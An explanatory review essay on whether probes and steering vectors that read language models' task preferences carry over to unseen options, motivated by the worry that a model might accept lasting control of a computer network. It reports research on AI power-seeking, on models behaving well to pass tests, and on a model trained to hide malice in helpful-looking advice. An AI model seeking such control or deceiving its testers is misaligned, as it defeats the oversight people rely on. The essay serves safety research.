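# Whether neural networks' internal value representations extend to unseen kinds of options

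## What does it mean to value an option one has never met?

When researchers repeatedly ask a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose one of two tasks and carry it out, it picks some tasks far more reliably than others. Researchers can predict which task it will pick from the numbers the network computes while it processes a task. It is much less clear whether such predictions hold for kinds of options the network has never faced.

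Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two openly available models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 6,000. The tasks came from chat logs, mathematics problems, harmful requests and similar collections, and fell into 14 topics. All were things a user might type, and none would give the assistant irrevocable administrator rights over a computer network. The models' choices therefore do not directly show whether the assistant would accept such rights.

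Here, an option is anything a system could choose or bring about, and a preference is a stable disposition to choose one option over another. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use this definition of preference in *AI Revealed Preferences*, partly because it leaves open whether a model feels anything.

### Why nobody can simply make the offer

Developers can test how a system values an ordinary task by offering it the task and watching what it does. They can't safely do this with lasting control of a network, because a failed test would be the harm they want to prevent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a system on inputs where bad behaviour does limited damage, but at some point they rely on it to reject options that would let it escape their control. They cannot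 check that it will do so in the real case without running the real risk, and a bad enough failure would leave no chance to try again.

Carlsmith thinks we can sometimes predict how an agent would treat an option it has never had. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, though Bob has never had one. Evidence of this kind, which does not come from a trial, is weaker for AI systems because testers may misjudge the behaviour they see, a system may behave well to pass the tests, and its inner workings are opaque. Fewer tests are also safe as systems grow more capable, because more situations then include a dangerous option.

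A fake offer only partly solves the problem. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares making such an offer to vetting a prospective dictator by making him mock dictator of his town. He knows the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job, so his restraint there is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

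The remaining approach is to look inside the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal representations and computations. One motive they give for this work is that nobody fully understands how these systems will behave in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in their supplement that one could in principle read a system's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. They object that inferring its states in the real situation from those observed in the laboratory depends on a theory that nobody has tested in the real situation. A method of reading value that worked only on options like the tested ones would not answer this objection.

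### Never offered, never described, never representable

An option can be foreign to a network in three ways, and discussions often run them together.

An option one has never met may be one that nobody has ever offered. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or becoming Google's Chief Technology Officer. The models processed these descriptions but had no chance to take the options.

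An option may also be one that nobody has described to the neural network. Lasting control of a computer network hardly qualifies for a language model trained on a large share of the world's text, since thrillers and security manuals often describe it. A researcher can also supply a missing description at any time.

A network may also be unable to represent the property that matters to an option's value. In that case no description helps, because the network's internal state is the same whether or not the property is present. Value can be read from that state without offering the network the option, but only if the network processes a description of the option, or a situation that contains it, and can represent the relevant property.

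De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, discusses how machines could learn what people value, but his definition of value can also be used for networks. He takes the value of an outcome to be how the agent would judge it on encountering it. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run from one. (Whether a preference exists before the agent has represented the option is a separate dispute, about what a successful reading would establish.) De Font-Reaulx says the problem is hard because an observer's model of someone's values could be right about every outcome the person has ever reacted to and still be wrong about all the others. Similarly, two networks could agree on all 6,000 of Gilg and colleagues' tasks but value control of the network differently.

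How far the new option lies from the tested ones also matters. It helps to separate four grades of novelty.

| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New example | Only the instance; the option belongs to a kind that researchers have tested | One more algebra problem, for an assistant that has chosen among hundreds |
| New combination | The way in which the option joins features that are each familiar | A love poem about tax law, for an assistant that has met love poems and tax questions separately |
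| Out-of-range option | The amount of a familiar feature, far above or below anything tested | Translating a whole library, for an assistant whose longest task ran to a few pages |
| New feature | A property for which the network has no representation yet | A red door and a green door, for a game-playing agent that trained only on grey images |

The grade depends on the network and the set of tested options as much as on the option itself. For an ordinary assistant, lasting control of a computer network is probably a new combination, since it joins system administration with permanence and no supervisor. It is also out of range, because it carries far more power than anything a user requests. It may also involve a new feature, depending on what the network has learned.

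### From choices to scores

To predict choices, researchers first turn them into numbers. Mazeika and colleagues show a model two outcomes, label them A and B, and require a one-letter answer. They repeat the question in both orders because models can favour whichever option comes first. The counts give a probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y.

They then fit a model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and assumes that the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so

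P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose writing a story has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.6, and sorting a list has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8. The top of the fraction is 0.8 and the bottom is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should pick the story in 79 of 100 trials. If both spreads were twice as large, the fraction would fall to 0.4 and the story would win only about 66 times.

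To fit the model, a program searches for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable. The fitted μ is the option's utility score. Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 5 to every μ changes no prediction, nor does doubling every μ and every σ together. A score of 1.2 therefore shows only how a task compares with the others, not whether the network values it positively.

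The fit produces a list of scores, one for each option put to the model, so an option that has never been compared with another has no score. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted such scores for seven models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. That is impressive, but those choices were new pairings of outcomes that already had scores, so the result does not reach even the lowest grade of novelty.

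Studies also differ in the kind of preference they measure. A stated preference is a model's answer about which option it would prefer, while a revealed preference is what it chooses when the choice has consequences. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences. Wang and colleagues made 20 models begin work on whatever they picked and found, for instance, that models chose the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

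In a study by Zhou and Ackerman, models' rankings of outcomes predicted their answers but did not affect how hard they worked. The models were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or grant abstract won a competition. Judges who did not know the condition preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons.

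Forcing a choice can also make a model seem to have a preference when it has little of one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer that two values were equal or that it depended. The models' "revealed" choices were decisions in detailed but hypothetical dilemmas, a looser standard than Wang and colleagues'. When neutral answers were allowed only for the abstract questions, the rank correlation between stated and revealed values rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in one large Llama model. When they were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

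A researcher can safely ask a model whether it would want control of a computer network, but the answer gives only a stated preference. The safety question is about the model's revealed preference, meaning what it would choose if it could actually take control, and this is harder to test safely.

### Features, probes and steering

While a network processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. One can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in that space. In the standard example, moving from the point for "king" along a male-to-female direction lands near the point for "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this example to work from 2013. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*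 (2026) writes the general idea as f(x) = Az(x). Here f(x) is the list of activations for the text x, z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present in x, and the columns of the matrix A are the features' directions. Most entries of z(x) are zero.

Some features do not fit this description. For example, Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Probes can also do poorly because researchers look for the wrong property. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, simple probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

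A probe is a simple model that predicts some quantity from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so the predicted utility score for an option with activations a is w·a + b. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to find the weights, 1,000 to tune the fitting procedure and another 1,000 to test the result. The weights w form a direction, which they call the preference vector. Unlike Thurstone's list, a probe gives a number for any text the network can process, including a description of an option that nobody has compared with another.

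A probe that predicts choices well may be tracking a descriptive property that happens to correlate with being chosen, rather than value itself. Gilg and colleagues give the example of an ice cream, which a system may represent as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). Even if the activations do contain information about value, the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations by adding that direction and checking whether behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the chance of picking the first task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to about 0.99 at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method produced no comparable change in Qwen-3.5-122B, the larger model.

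### Value as a function of features

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a preference is only an ordering of two options and does not contain the reason for the ordering. Predicting how preferences will extend to novel options requires knowing how they are computed from reasons and values. The hypothesis to be tested is that the network computes the value of an option x as V(φ(x)), where φ(x) is the strengths of the features it represents when it processes x, and V is one fixed rule for all options. Value is then defined for any option whose features the network can represent, even if nobody has ever offered it.

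Wang and colleagues do a version of this using behaviour alone. They labelled questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature contributes to a question's chances of being chosen, with the others held constant, on the Elo scale used in chess. A high potential to be helpful added 204 points, and a high likelihood that the honest answer would be unwelcome subtracted 310. A question with both properties therefore scores −106, so a model should choose it over a question at the baseline on both about 35 per cent of the time, even if no model has seen that question before. The hypothesis is the same kind of claim about the inside of the neural network, with φ(x) taken from activations instead of labels. If V already gives some weight to power, permanence and freedom from supervision, it already assigns a value to lasting control of a computer network.

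V need not be a sum of weights. In de Font-Reaulx's account, an outcome's value is the value it has in itself plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes the agent cares about. If having the flu counts as −10 and a vaccination with no value in itself cuts the risk from 30 to 10 per cent, the vaccination is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. For a network that works this way, φ(x) would have to include the network's representation of the option's likely consequences. The hypothesis also leaves open whether the network stores values or computes them when an option appears.

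That V is defined for an unseen option means little by itself, since a formula gives a number for any input, even nonsense. The claim has content only if the number matches the choice the network would make when the option is actually present. V must also give the same value to two options that differ only in a property the network cannot represent, because φ is the same for both.

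## How is value found inside a language model?

If a network computes an option's value from features, its activations should contain some information about that value while it processes a description of the option. To find it, researchers usually pick a behaviour that seems to express value, turn it into a number, and search for a direction or a group of neurons that predicts the number. They do not all find the same thing, because they pick different behaviours.

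### Scores for 500 outcomes

The most direct way to find value in a model is to look for its preferences between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues drew up 500 written outcomes and required 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between them in pairs. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected which pairs to test. It started with random pairs, fitted utility scores, and then prioritised pairs of outcomes that had similar scores and had appeared in few comparisons. It stopped after about 9,000 pairs, and the model answered each pair ten times in each order.

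When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The team concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", which becomes a 50–50 split when averaged over the two orders.

Larger models' choices looked more like a ranking, with fewer cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. The probability of a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The fitted scores predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, while scores fitted to coin flips got about 50 per cent right.

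These results all concern behaviour. To look inside, the team gave open models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility from the activations. They then put the predictions into Thurstone's formula and counted how often the result matched the model's own choice between two outcomes. In small models the best probe did little better than chance. In the largest, with some 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it came close to the accuracy of the directly fitted scores. Since the model saw only one outcome at a time, the probe cannot have been detecting which of two answer letters the model was about to print.

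The team tested the probes on randomly held-out pairs and describes no separate split by outcome. With 9,000 pairs spread over 500 outcomes, each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons, so both outcomes in a test pair were almost certainly also used to fit the probe. A linear probe also has thousands of weights, far more than there are outcomes, so it could in principle reproduce any 500 scores exactly, even random ones. The weak results in small models are evidence against pure memorisation, because a probe that had only memorised should have matched the fitted scores there too. But the test still doesn't show whether a probe works on outcomes it wasn't fitted on.

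Two of the team's behavioural results come closer to testing how models value unseen options. The first concerns uncertain outcomes. Suppose a model scores victory for one Democratic candidate at 1.0 and for another at 0.5, and assigns a 60 per cent chance to the first and 40 per cent to the second if a Democrat wins. A Democratic victory should then score 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Scores derived from larger models' choices were closer to such expected values, even when the question gave no probabilities.

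The other result is that the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b often fitted the scores for N units of a good very well. If a is 0.5, every tenfold increase in N adds about 1.15 to the score, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The curve gives scores for amounts far outside the tested range, but the team used it to compare goods and did not use it to predict choices about held-out amounts. Neither result involves activations, so neither shows that a probe would follow the same rule.

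### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, first tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on opinions. They gave it 134 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", chosen so that it supported about half. They asked it to support or oppose each one, or to rate its support from 0 to 9. They recorded the model's activations just before the answer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction separated support from opposition. At layer 28 of 48, a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

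The axis also applied beyond opinions. Lu and colleagues derived a second axis from claims about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b", and a third from words that the model sorted into positive and negative. Positions along the opinion axis correlated at 0.995 with those along the alphabet axis and at 0.964 with those along the word axis. The researchers call it the valence-assent axis because it represents both how good something is (valence) and whether the model agrees with a claim (assent).

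They tested it by steering. Pushing activations towards "support" made the model call more news headlines positive and favour "correct" over "incorrect", but had no reliable effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". When they steered against the truth and asked the model to reason before answering, it defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h". All eight models they tested, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, produced more of these coherent arguments from false premises under stronger steering.

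Whether the axis follows the truth or the model's own answer depends on the model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In the alphabet task, the axis in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the model's own answers with an AUC of 0.999 and the correct answers with an AUC of only 0.719. In the 72-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.938 for the model's own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones. "Assent" seems to describe what the axis represents well in the small model but less well in the largest.

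### Expecting to succeed

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, "value" refers more narrowly to the reward a system can expect from its present state onwards. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for this quantity. It sets the reward at 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

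The team's probe is a small two-layer network. They trained it to bring its estimate at each step closer to its estimate at the next, and its last estimate closer to the actual result. They then removed the inputs that the probe weighted least. Fewer than 1 per cent of a layer's activations were enough to predict success about as well as all of them, before the model had written any of its answer. The team calls these activations "value neurons". A second group, "dopamine neurons", predicts changes in the chance of success, and the two groups together form the sparse reward subsystem of the paper's title. If a paragraph of reasoning raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, the change to be predicted is 0.5 (with no discount for delay).

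The early predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, one in mathematics and one in science, value neurons reached an average AUC of 0.67 with the most favourable amount of pruning. Question length alone reached 0.62, and in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it did better than value neurons on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly measuring how hard a question looks.

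In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game to find a direction for expected success in Qwen3-8B. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and the user replies only +1 or −1. For example, if the rule is to include a dash, the assistant writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it" once it has worked this out. For each conversation, the team subtracted the average activations before the point where the rewrite satisfies the rule (here, the dash) from the average after it. They then averaged these differences over all conversations to get the direction. On 25 rules not used to build it, the direction distinguished words before that point from words after it with an AUC above 0.95.

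The direction also worked outside the game. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, values along it were lower in solutions where the model corrected itself, and they dropped just before it did so. Correct programs scored higher than versions with bugs or shuffled lines. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less often and write code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

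### Liking, succeeding, agreeing and pleasing

Preferring an option is different from expecting to succeed at it, expecting it to please the user, or agreeing that a statement is true. An assistant asked to sort 10,000 names alphabetically may expect to succeed and to please the user, yet still prefer almost any other task. It may choose to work on a famous unsolved problem even though it expects to fail. It can also agree that Paris is the capital of France without having any preference. Only preference bears directly on whether the assistant would take lasting control of a computer network. A probe for expected success could give a low score to a model that wanted control but expected the attempt to fail.

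Jiang and colleagues have direct evidence that liking an option differs from expecting to succeed. They trained each of 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. When the assistant itself had produced the favoured word, that word had the highest value among the options in 36 per cent of trials after training, up from 21 per cent. When the word only appeared in the user's list, its value showed no such increase. Steering the value of a listed word also didn't make the assistant pick it more often. This is a serious limitation for reading the value of a dangerous option, because a researcher would want to read it from a description, before the model had done anything.

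Developers train separate networks, called reward models, to predict human approval, meaning which answers people will prefer. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing these predictions with a language model's own values. In the guessing game, approval and success cannot be separated, because the assistant's only goal is the user's +1. Jiang and colleagues find that, after the later stages of training, Qwen assigns low value to politically sensitive questions. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the low value may reflect a prediction of a bad answer or of disapproval. The low value alone also does not show that Qwen would avoid such questions if it could choose.

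Treating closely related value signals as interchangeable is risky. In Lu and colleagues' main model, positions along the opinion axis and the word axis correlated at 0.964, but the two directions, compared entry by entry, correlated at only 0.556. To see how both can be true, take two directions in a plane, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. If every tested option lies on the horizontal axis, an option at (x, 0) gets x from the first direction and 0.6x from the second, so the two sets of readings correlate perfectly. But a new option at (0, 1) gets 0 from the first and 0.8 from the second. Two probes' readings can therefore match closely on every option researchers have tested and still diverge on a new option that differs in some other respect.

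A model's representations of different kinds of value can also overlap. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) compared moral, grammatical and economic value in several models. Some models rated well-formed sentences as ungrammatical if they described moral wrongs, and rated objects as worth less if someone had used them to do harm. Removing the direction for moral value from the activations brought the grammatical and economic ratings closer to people's. In such a model, a probe for an object's worth could partly be measuring whether the surrounding text describes something immoral.

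### From decodable to used

Decoding a quantity from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Similarly, a radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand does not use that estimate.

Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. This links the scores to behaviour beyond the forced choices. But the researchers did not steer along their probes' directions, so those directions might play no part in producing the behaviour.

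Lu and colleagues did intervene on the axis, and it clearly affects what their models write, but it is less clear whether it affects preference. They added the same vector at every position in the prompt, so both options were pushed in the same direction. This can make a model more inclined to agree or to produce a positive word, which would explain why "correct" gained on "incorrect" while "apple" and "banana" stayed level, but it cannot easily make one option more attractive than another. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference vector more directly by pushing the two options in opposite directions.

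Xu and colleagues removed the value signal from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero. The model normally solves 75.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. With the value neurons zeroed, it solved 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. In one of the four layers, zeroing the value neurons also lowered accuracy on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent but hardly changed recall of facts.

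If these neurons only tracked how well things were going, one would expect a model without them to give up too early or too late, but to keep most of its ability to solve problems. The fall is so large that they may carry something else that reasoning needs. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, and say the selected neurons may overlap with those whose activations are unusually large, which is a possible confound. They also used the dopamine neurons' predictions to choose among four candidates for each next paragraph of a solution, which raised average accuracy to 72.3 per cent, against 66.1 for a random choice. That experiment shows that researchers can use the signal, but the model itself may not use it.

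The steering results of Jiang and colleagues are easier to interpret because the model's behaviour changed as their account predicts. When steered toward higher expected success, the model backtracked less. This is fairly good evidence that one model uses its representation of expected success. The experiment with the listed words showed that this evidence does not extend to preference.

### How new were the test options?

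The four grades of novelty are meant for options, but some teams tested things that are not really options, such as claims about the alphabet. The table therefore applies the grades to whatever each team tested. Each grade is based on the most novel test of the signal itself and leaves out purely behavioural results.

| Study | What the signal predicts | Material used to find it | Furthest test | Grade |
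|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which outcome the model says it prefers | 500 written outcomes | New pairs of the same outcomes | Below new example |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether the answer will be correct | Mostly mathematics problems | Problems kept out of the fit | New example |
| Lu and colleagues | Support for a statement | 134 statements on 30 topics | Headlines, word pairs, the alphabet | New combination |
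| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the current course will succeed | Guessing games with hidden rules | Competition mathematics and code | New combination |

Xu and colleagues found that value neurons for different sets of questions overlap far more than expected by chance. This shows that the signal sits in similar places, but because they trained a new probe for each set, it doesn't show that a probe fitted to one set works on another. Lu and colleagues left out ten of their 40 topics when they derived the axis, and those ten could have provided a clean test on new topics. But after pilot runs showed similar effects, they pooled those statements with the rest for the steering experiments.

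None of the four studies tests a signal on an out-of-range option or a new feature. The signals for agreement and expected success generalized furthest. Of the four studies, only Mazeika and colleagues' fitted probes to preferences between outcomes, and its test was the narrowest.

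## Does a preference direction carry over to new kinds of task?

To test whether a preference probe works on new kinds of task, Gilg and colleagues fitted one without any tasks on a given topic, such as mathematics, and then checked whether it predicted how strongly the model favoured tasks on that topic.

### Leaving out a whole topic

The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted them into the 14 topics.

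The utility scores came from the model's choices between two tasks, but the probe's input came from one task at a time. The team gave the model a single task, with no mention of a choice, and recorded the activations at the end of the user's message. The probe has to predict from those activations how often the model would choose that task over another.

On new tasks from familiar topics, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.867 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B. For the leave-one-topic-out test, the team fitted a probe on 13 topics, used it to score the tasks in the fourteenth, and repeated this until every topic had been left out once. With these predictions pooled, the correlation was 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen. The share of the variation in scores that the probe accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 75 to 70 per cent in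 Gemma and from 89 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

That loss is small. A probe that had learned only which topics the model likes would have had no basis for predicting the model's preferences on a topic missing from its training data.

The test is somewhat easier than it sounds, though, because the training data still include topics similar to the one left out. When harmful requests are left out, the data still include questions about security and law, and when mathematics is left out, they still include coding. Pooling the predictions across topics also mixes two abilities, predicting a topic's average score and ranking the tasks within it. A probe that predicted only the averages correctly could still correlate well with the scores, since average preference scores differ much more between some topics than others. A good pooled figure could also hide a serious failure on one or two topics.

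The team also refitted the scores and the probe, leaving out one of the five collections each time. This checks whether the scores and the direction depend heavily on any one collection. It doesn't test prediction on the omitted collection, so it adds little evidence about whether the direction carries over to new kinds of task.

### How much does the wording give away?

Gilg and colleagues fitted a second probe to the output of a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to test how well a probe could predict the models' choices from descriptive properties alone, such as a task's length or tone. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers that captures its content, mainly so that search engines can match similar texts. It doesn't choose between tasks, so any success the second probe has should come mostly from what the tasks are about.

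| Whose choices | What the probe was fitted to | Familiar topics | Left-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's | Gemma's activations | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemma's | Encoder's output | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen's | Qwen's activations | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Qwen's | Encoder's output | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Gilg and colleagues show the encoder's correlations only in a chart, so the encoder figures in the table come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, and are less certain than the others. They are consistent with the team's statement that the gap between the two probes widens when a topic is left out. By these figures, the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.27 in Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.16 in Qwen.

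So a good description of a task predicts a lot about whether a model will choose it, especially on familiar topics. The encoder's probe is less useful on topics it wasn't trained on. The models' own activations contain information that carries over better, but that doesn't show that the information represents value.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the project on the forum LessWrong, used 10,000 tasks in 12 topics and compared Gemma with an encoder of only 22 million parameters. On left-out topics, the encoder reached a correlation of 0.35, against Gemma's 0.82. A commenter objected that the encoder was too small for a fair comparison and suggested the 8-billion-parameter one. The author agreed, tried it, and found that it did almost as well as the pre-trained version of Gemma, meaning the network before developers trained it to be an assistant.

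Pre-trained Gemma reached 0.63. It has only learned to continue text and probably has no preferences of its own, yet its activations predict much of what the finished assistant will choose. Assistant training added the rest, and made the most difference on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding.

One explanation is that training gave the network preferences and that the probe detects them. Another is that training taught the network to gather a better summary of the user's request at the end of the message, which would help any probe. The author raised this possibility in the comments on the forum write-up and conceded that comparing the two versions of Gemma could not rule it out. A commenter suggested fitting probes to one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If a model's own activations predict its choices better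 than another model's do, a good summary can't fully explain the probe's success. The author replied that most models have similar preferences, which would make the result hard to interpret, but planned to try the test on models whose preferences differ enough.

Another commenter wondered whether the probe was tracking which text was likely to come next in the answer. The author replied that the probe is applied to a single task, with no choice involved. This answers the objection well, because a model given only one task will normally write about that task whether or not it has a preference for it. The objection about better summaries is harder to answer, and the leave-one-topic-out test alone is not enough to resolve it.

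### The same task under a different preference

Keeping the task the same and changing what the model prefers separates value from description more directly. The team put instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task, covering eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. They measured how much each instruction changed the model's chance of picking a task and the probe's score for that task. On tasks about the instruction's subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Across all tasks, including unrelated ones, the forum write-up reports a correlation of 0.65.

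They then tested tasks that combined something the instruction made the model like with something it made the model dislike. For example, one instruction had the model love cheese and find mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the change in the probe's score still correlated at 0.88 with the change in behaviour.

In the subtlest version, the model received a ten-sentence biography of the character it was to play. The two conditions differed in only one sentence, which said that the character found a certain subject either fascinating or painfully dull. Out of 50 tasks, the probe's output changed most between conditions on the task matching that subject in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

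These results make it unlikely that the probe only responds to the task's topic. But it could still be responding to a description rather than a value, since the instruction is text too, and a network could represent "this task is about something the character likes" without the model valuing anything. Even the text encoder can follow some instructions, according to an experiment on truth.

Gilg and colleagues gave the models 500 true and 500 false statements, either asking the model to say them or inserting them as the model's own answer. On average, the probe scored true statements higher than false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91 per cent of the time in Gemma and 82 per cent in Qwen. The probe's training data contained no true-or-false labels. When the team told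 Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher instead, by 1.84 standard deviations.

This generalization is impressive but ambiguous. The models may prefer saying true things, or the probe may have picked up some of the general agreement that Lu and colleagues found along their axis for "good" and "true". The encoder separated true from false statements about as well as the preference vector did, and its difference between the two also reversed when the prompt contained an order to lie.

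In one test, the encoder's scores did not reverse with the persona as the Gemma probe's did. The team took 500 harmful requests, had a language model write a harmless counterpart to each, and gave every request an answer that complied with it. With Gemma in its default persona, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 points below the harmless ones. With Gemma playing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty, it scored them 1.15 points above. For the encoder, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01, so the harmful exchanges still scored lower. A persona without evil tastes also reduced the difference in Gemma but did not reverse it, so having a persona isn't enough to cause the reversal.

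This flip is the best evidence that the preference vector has to do with value, because a description of the same text doesn't produce it. But the flip is fragile, appearing cleanly only in Gemma and only at the end of the inserted answer. At the end of the user's message, the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrank towards zero in both models but kept its sign. The same happened in Qwen even after the answer. At the user's message, the encoder also distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector did, which is the opposite of what we would want for recognising a dangerous option from its description.

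### Probes fitted to one character and used on another

The team studied six personas alongside the default assistant: the evil persona, a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, a strategist who craves influence, and Aura, who claims to have experiences. For each persona, the team measured preferences over all the tasks again, then applied the assistant's probe to the network's activations while the network played that persona.

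For all six characters, the probe predicted the character's scores better than the assistant's own scores did. The evil character's scores correlated at +0.243 with the probe's predictions and at −0.146 with the assistant's scores. The probe could not have done better than the assistant's scores if it only tracked what the assistant would like. Although it was trained on the assistant's choices, it evidently detects something in the activations that changes with the character.

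But a correlation of 0.243 is low, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil character's scores. The forum write-up had reported −0.16 for a character with the same name and a very similar description, so even the sign seems to depend on details of the set-up.

To check whose preferences the probes mainly picked up, the team applied probes fitted to one non-assistant character to the activations of another. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the character the network was playing and at 0.67 with those of the character used to fit the probe. A probe applied to a new character therefore still mostly predicts the original character's preferences. Fitting one probe to several characters improved its predictions for new ones. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on new characters rose from 0.49 with one character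 in the data to 0.71 with four.

In their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the personas they tested, which fits these numbers better.

All these characters came from instructions in the prompt. Training can also change a character permanently, which is more worrying because the prompt would not reveal bad preferences that a model had picked up in training. The results for trained characters conflict. Other researchers had trained versions of a small Llama model into different characters, one of which hid malice in helpful-looking advice. A probe fitted to the ordinary Llama assistant predicted these versions' choices better than the assistant's own scores did, at least at the best layer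 for each version, and it reached 0.25 for the malicious one.

Gilg and colleagues then trained their own sadist from Qwen, using 1,485 examples. The resulting model picked the harmful task in 78 per cent of pairs and kept nearly all of its general ability. The assistant's probe, which had reached a correlation of 0.94 on the ordinary model, correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10. A probe fitted to the sadist reached 0.71, so its preferences were still readable. This result covers only one model and one training method, but it shows that retraining a model can leave a previously excellent probe unable to predict its preferences.

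### Pushing the model along the direction

Steering moved Gemma's chance of picking a task from about 0.01 to 0.99 on 150 pairs of tasks, using a push of at most 6 per cent of the activations' usual size. The team chose that maximum after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

The forum write-up had found a shift of only about 17 per cent, on pairs where Gemma was undecided. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since pushing along the preference direction works best around layer 23 of Gemma's 62, whereas the probe predicts best around layer 32.

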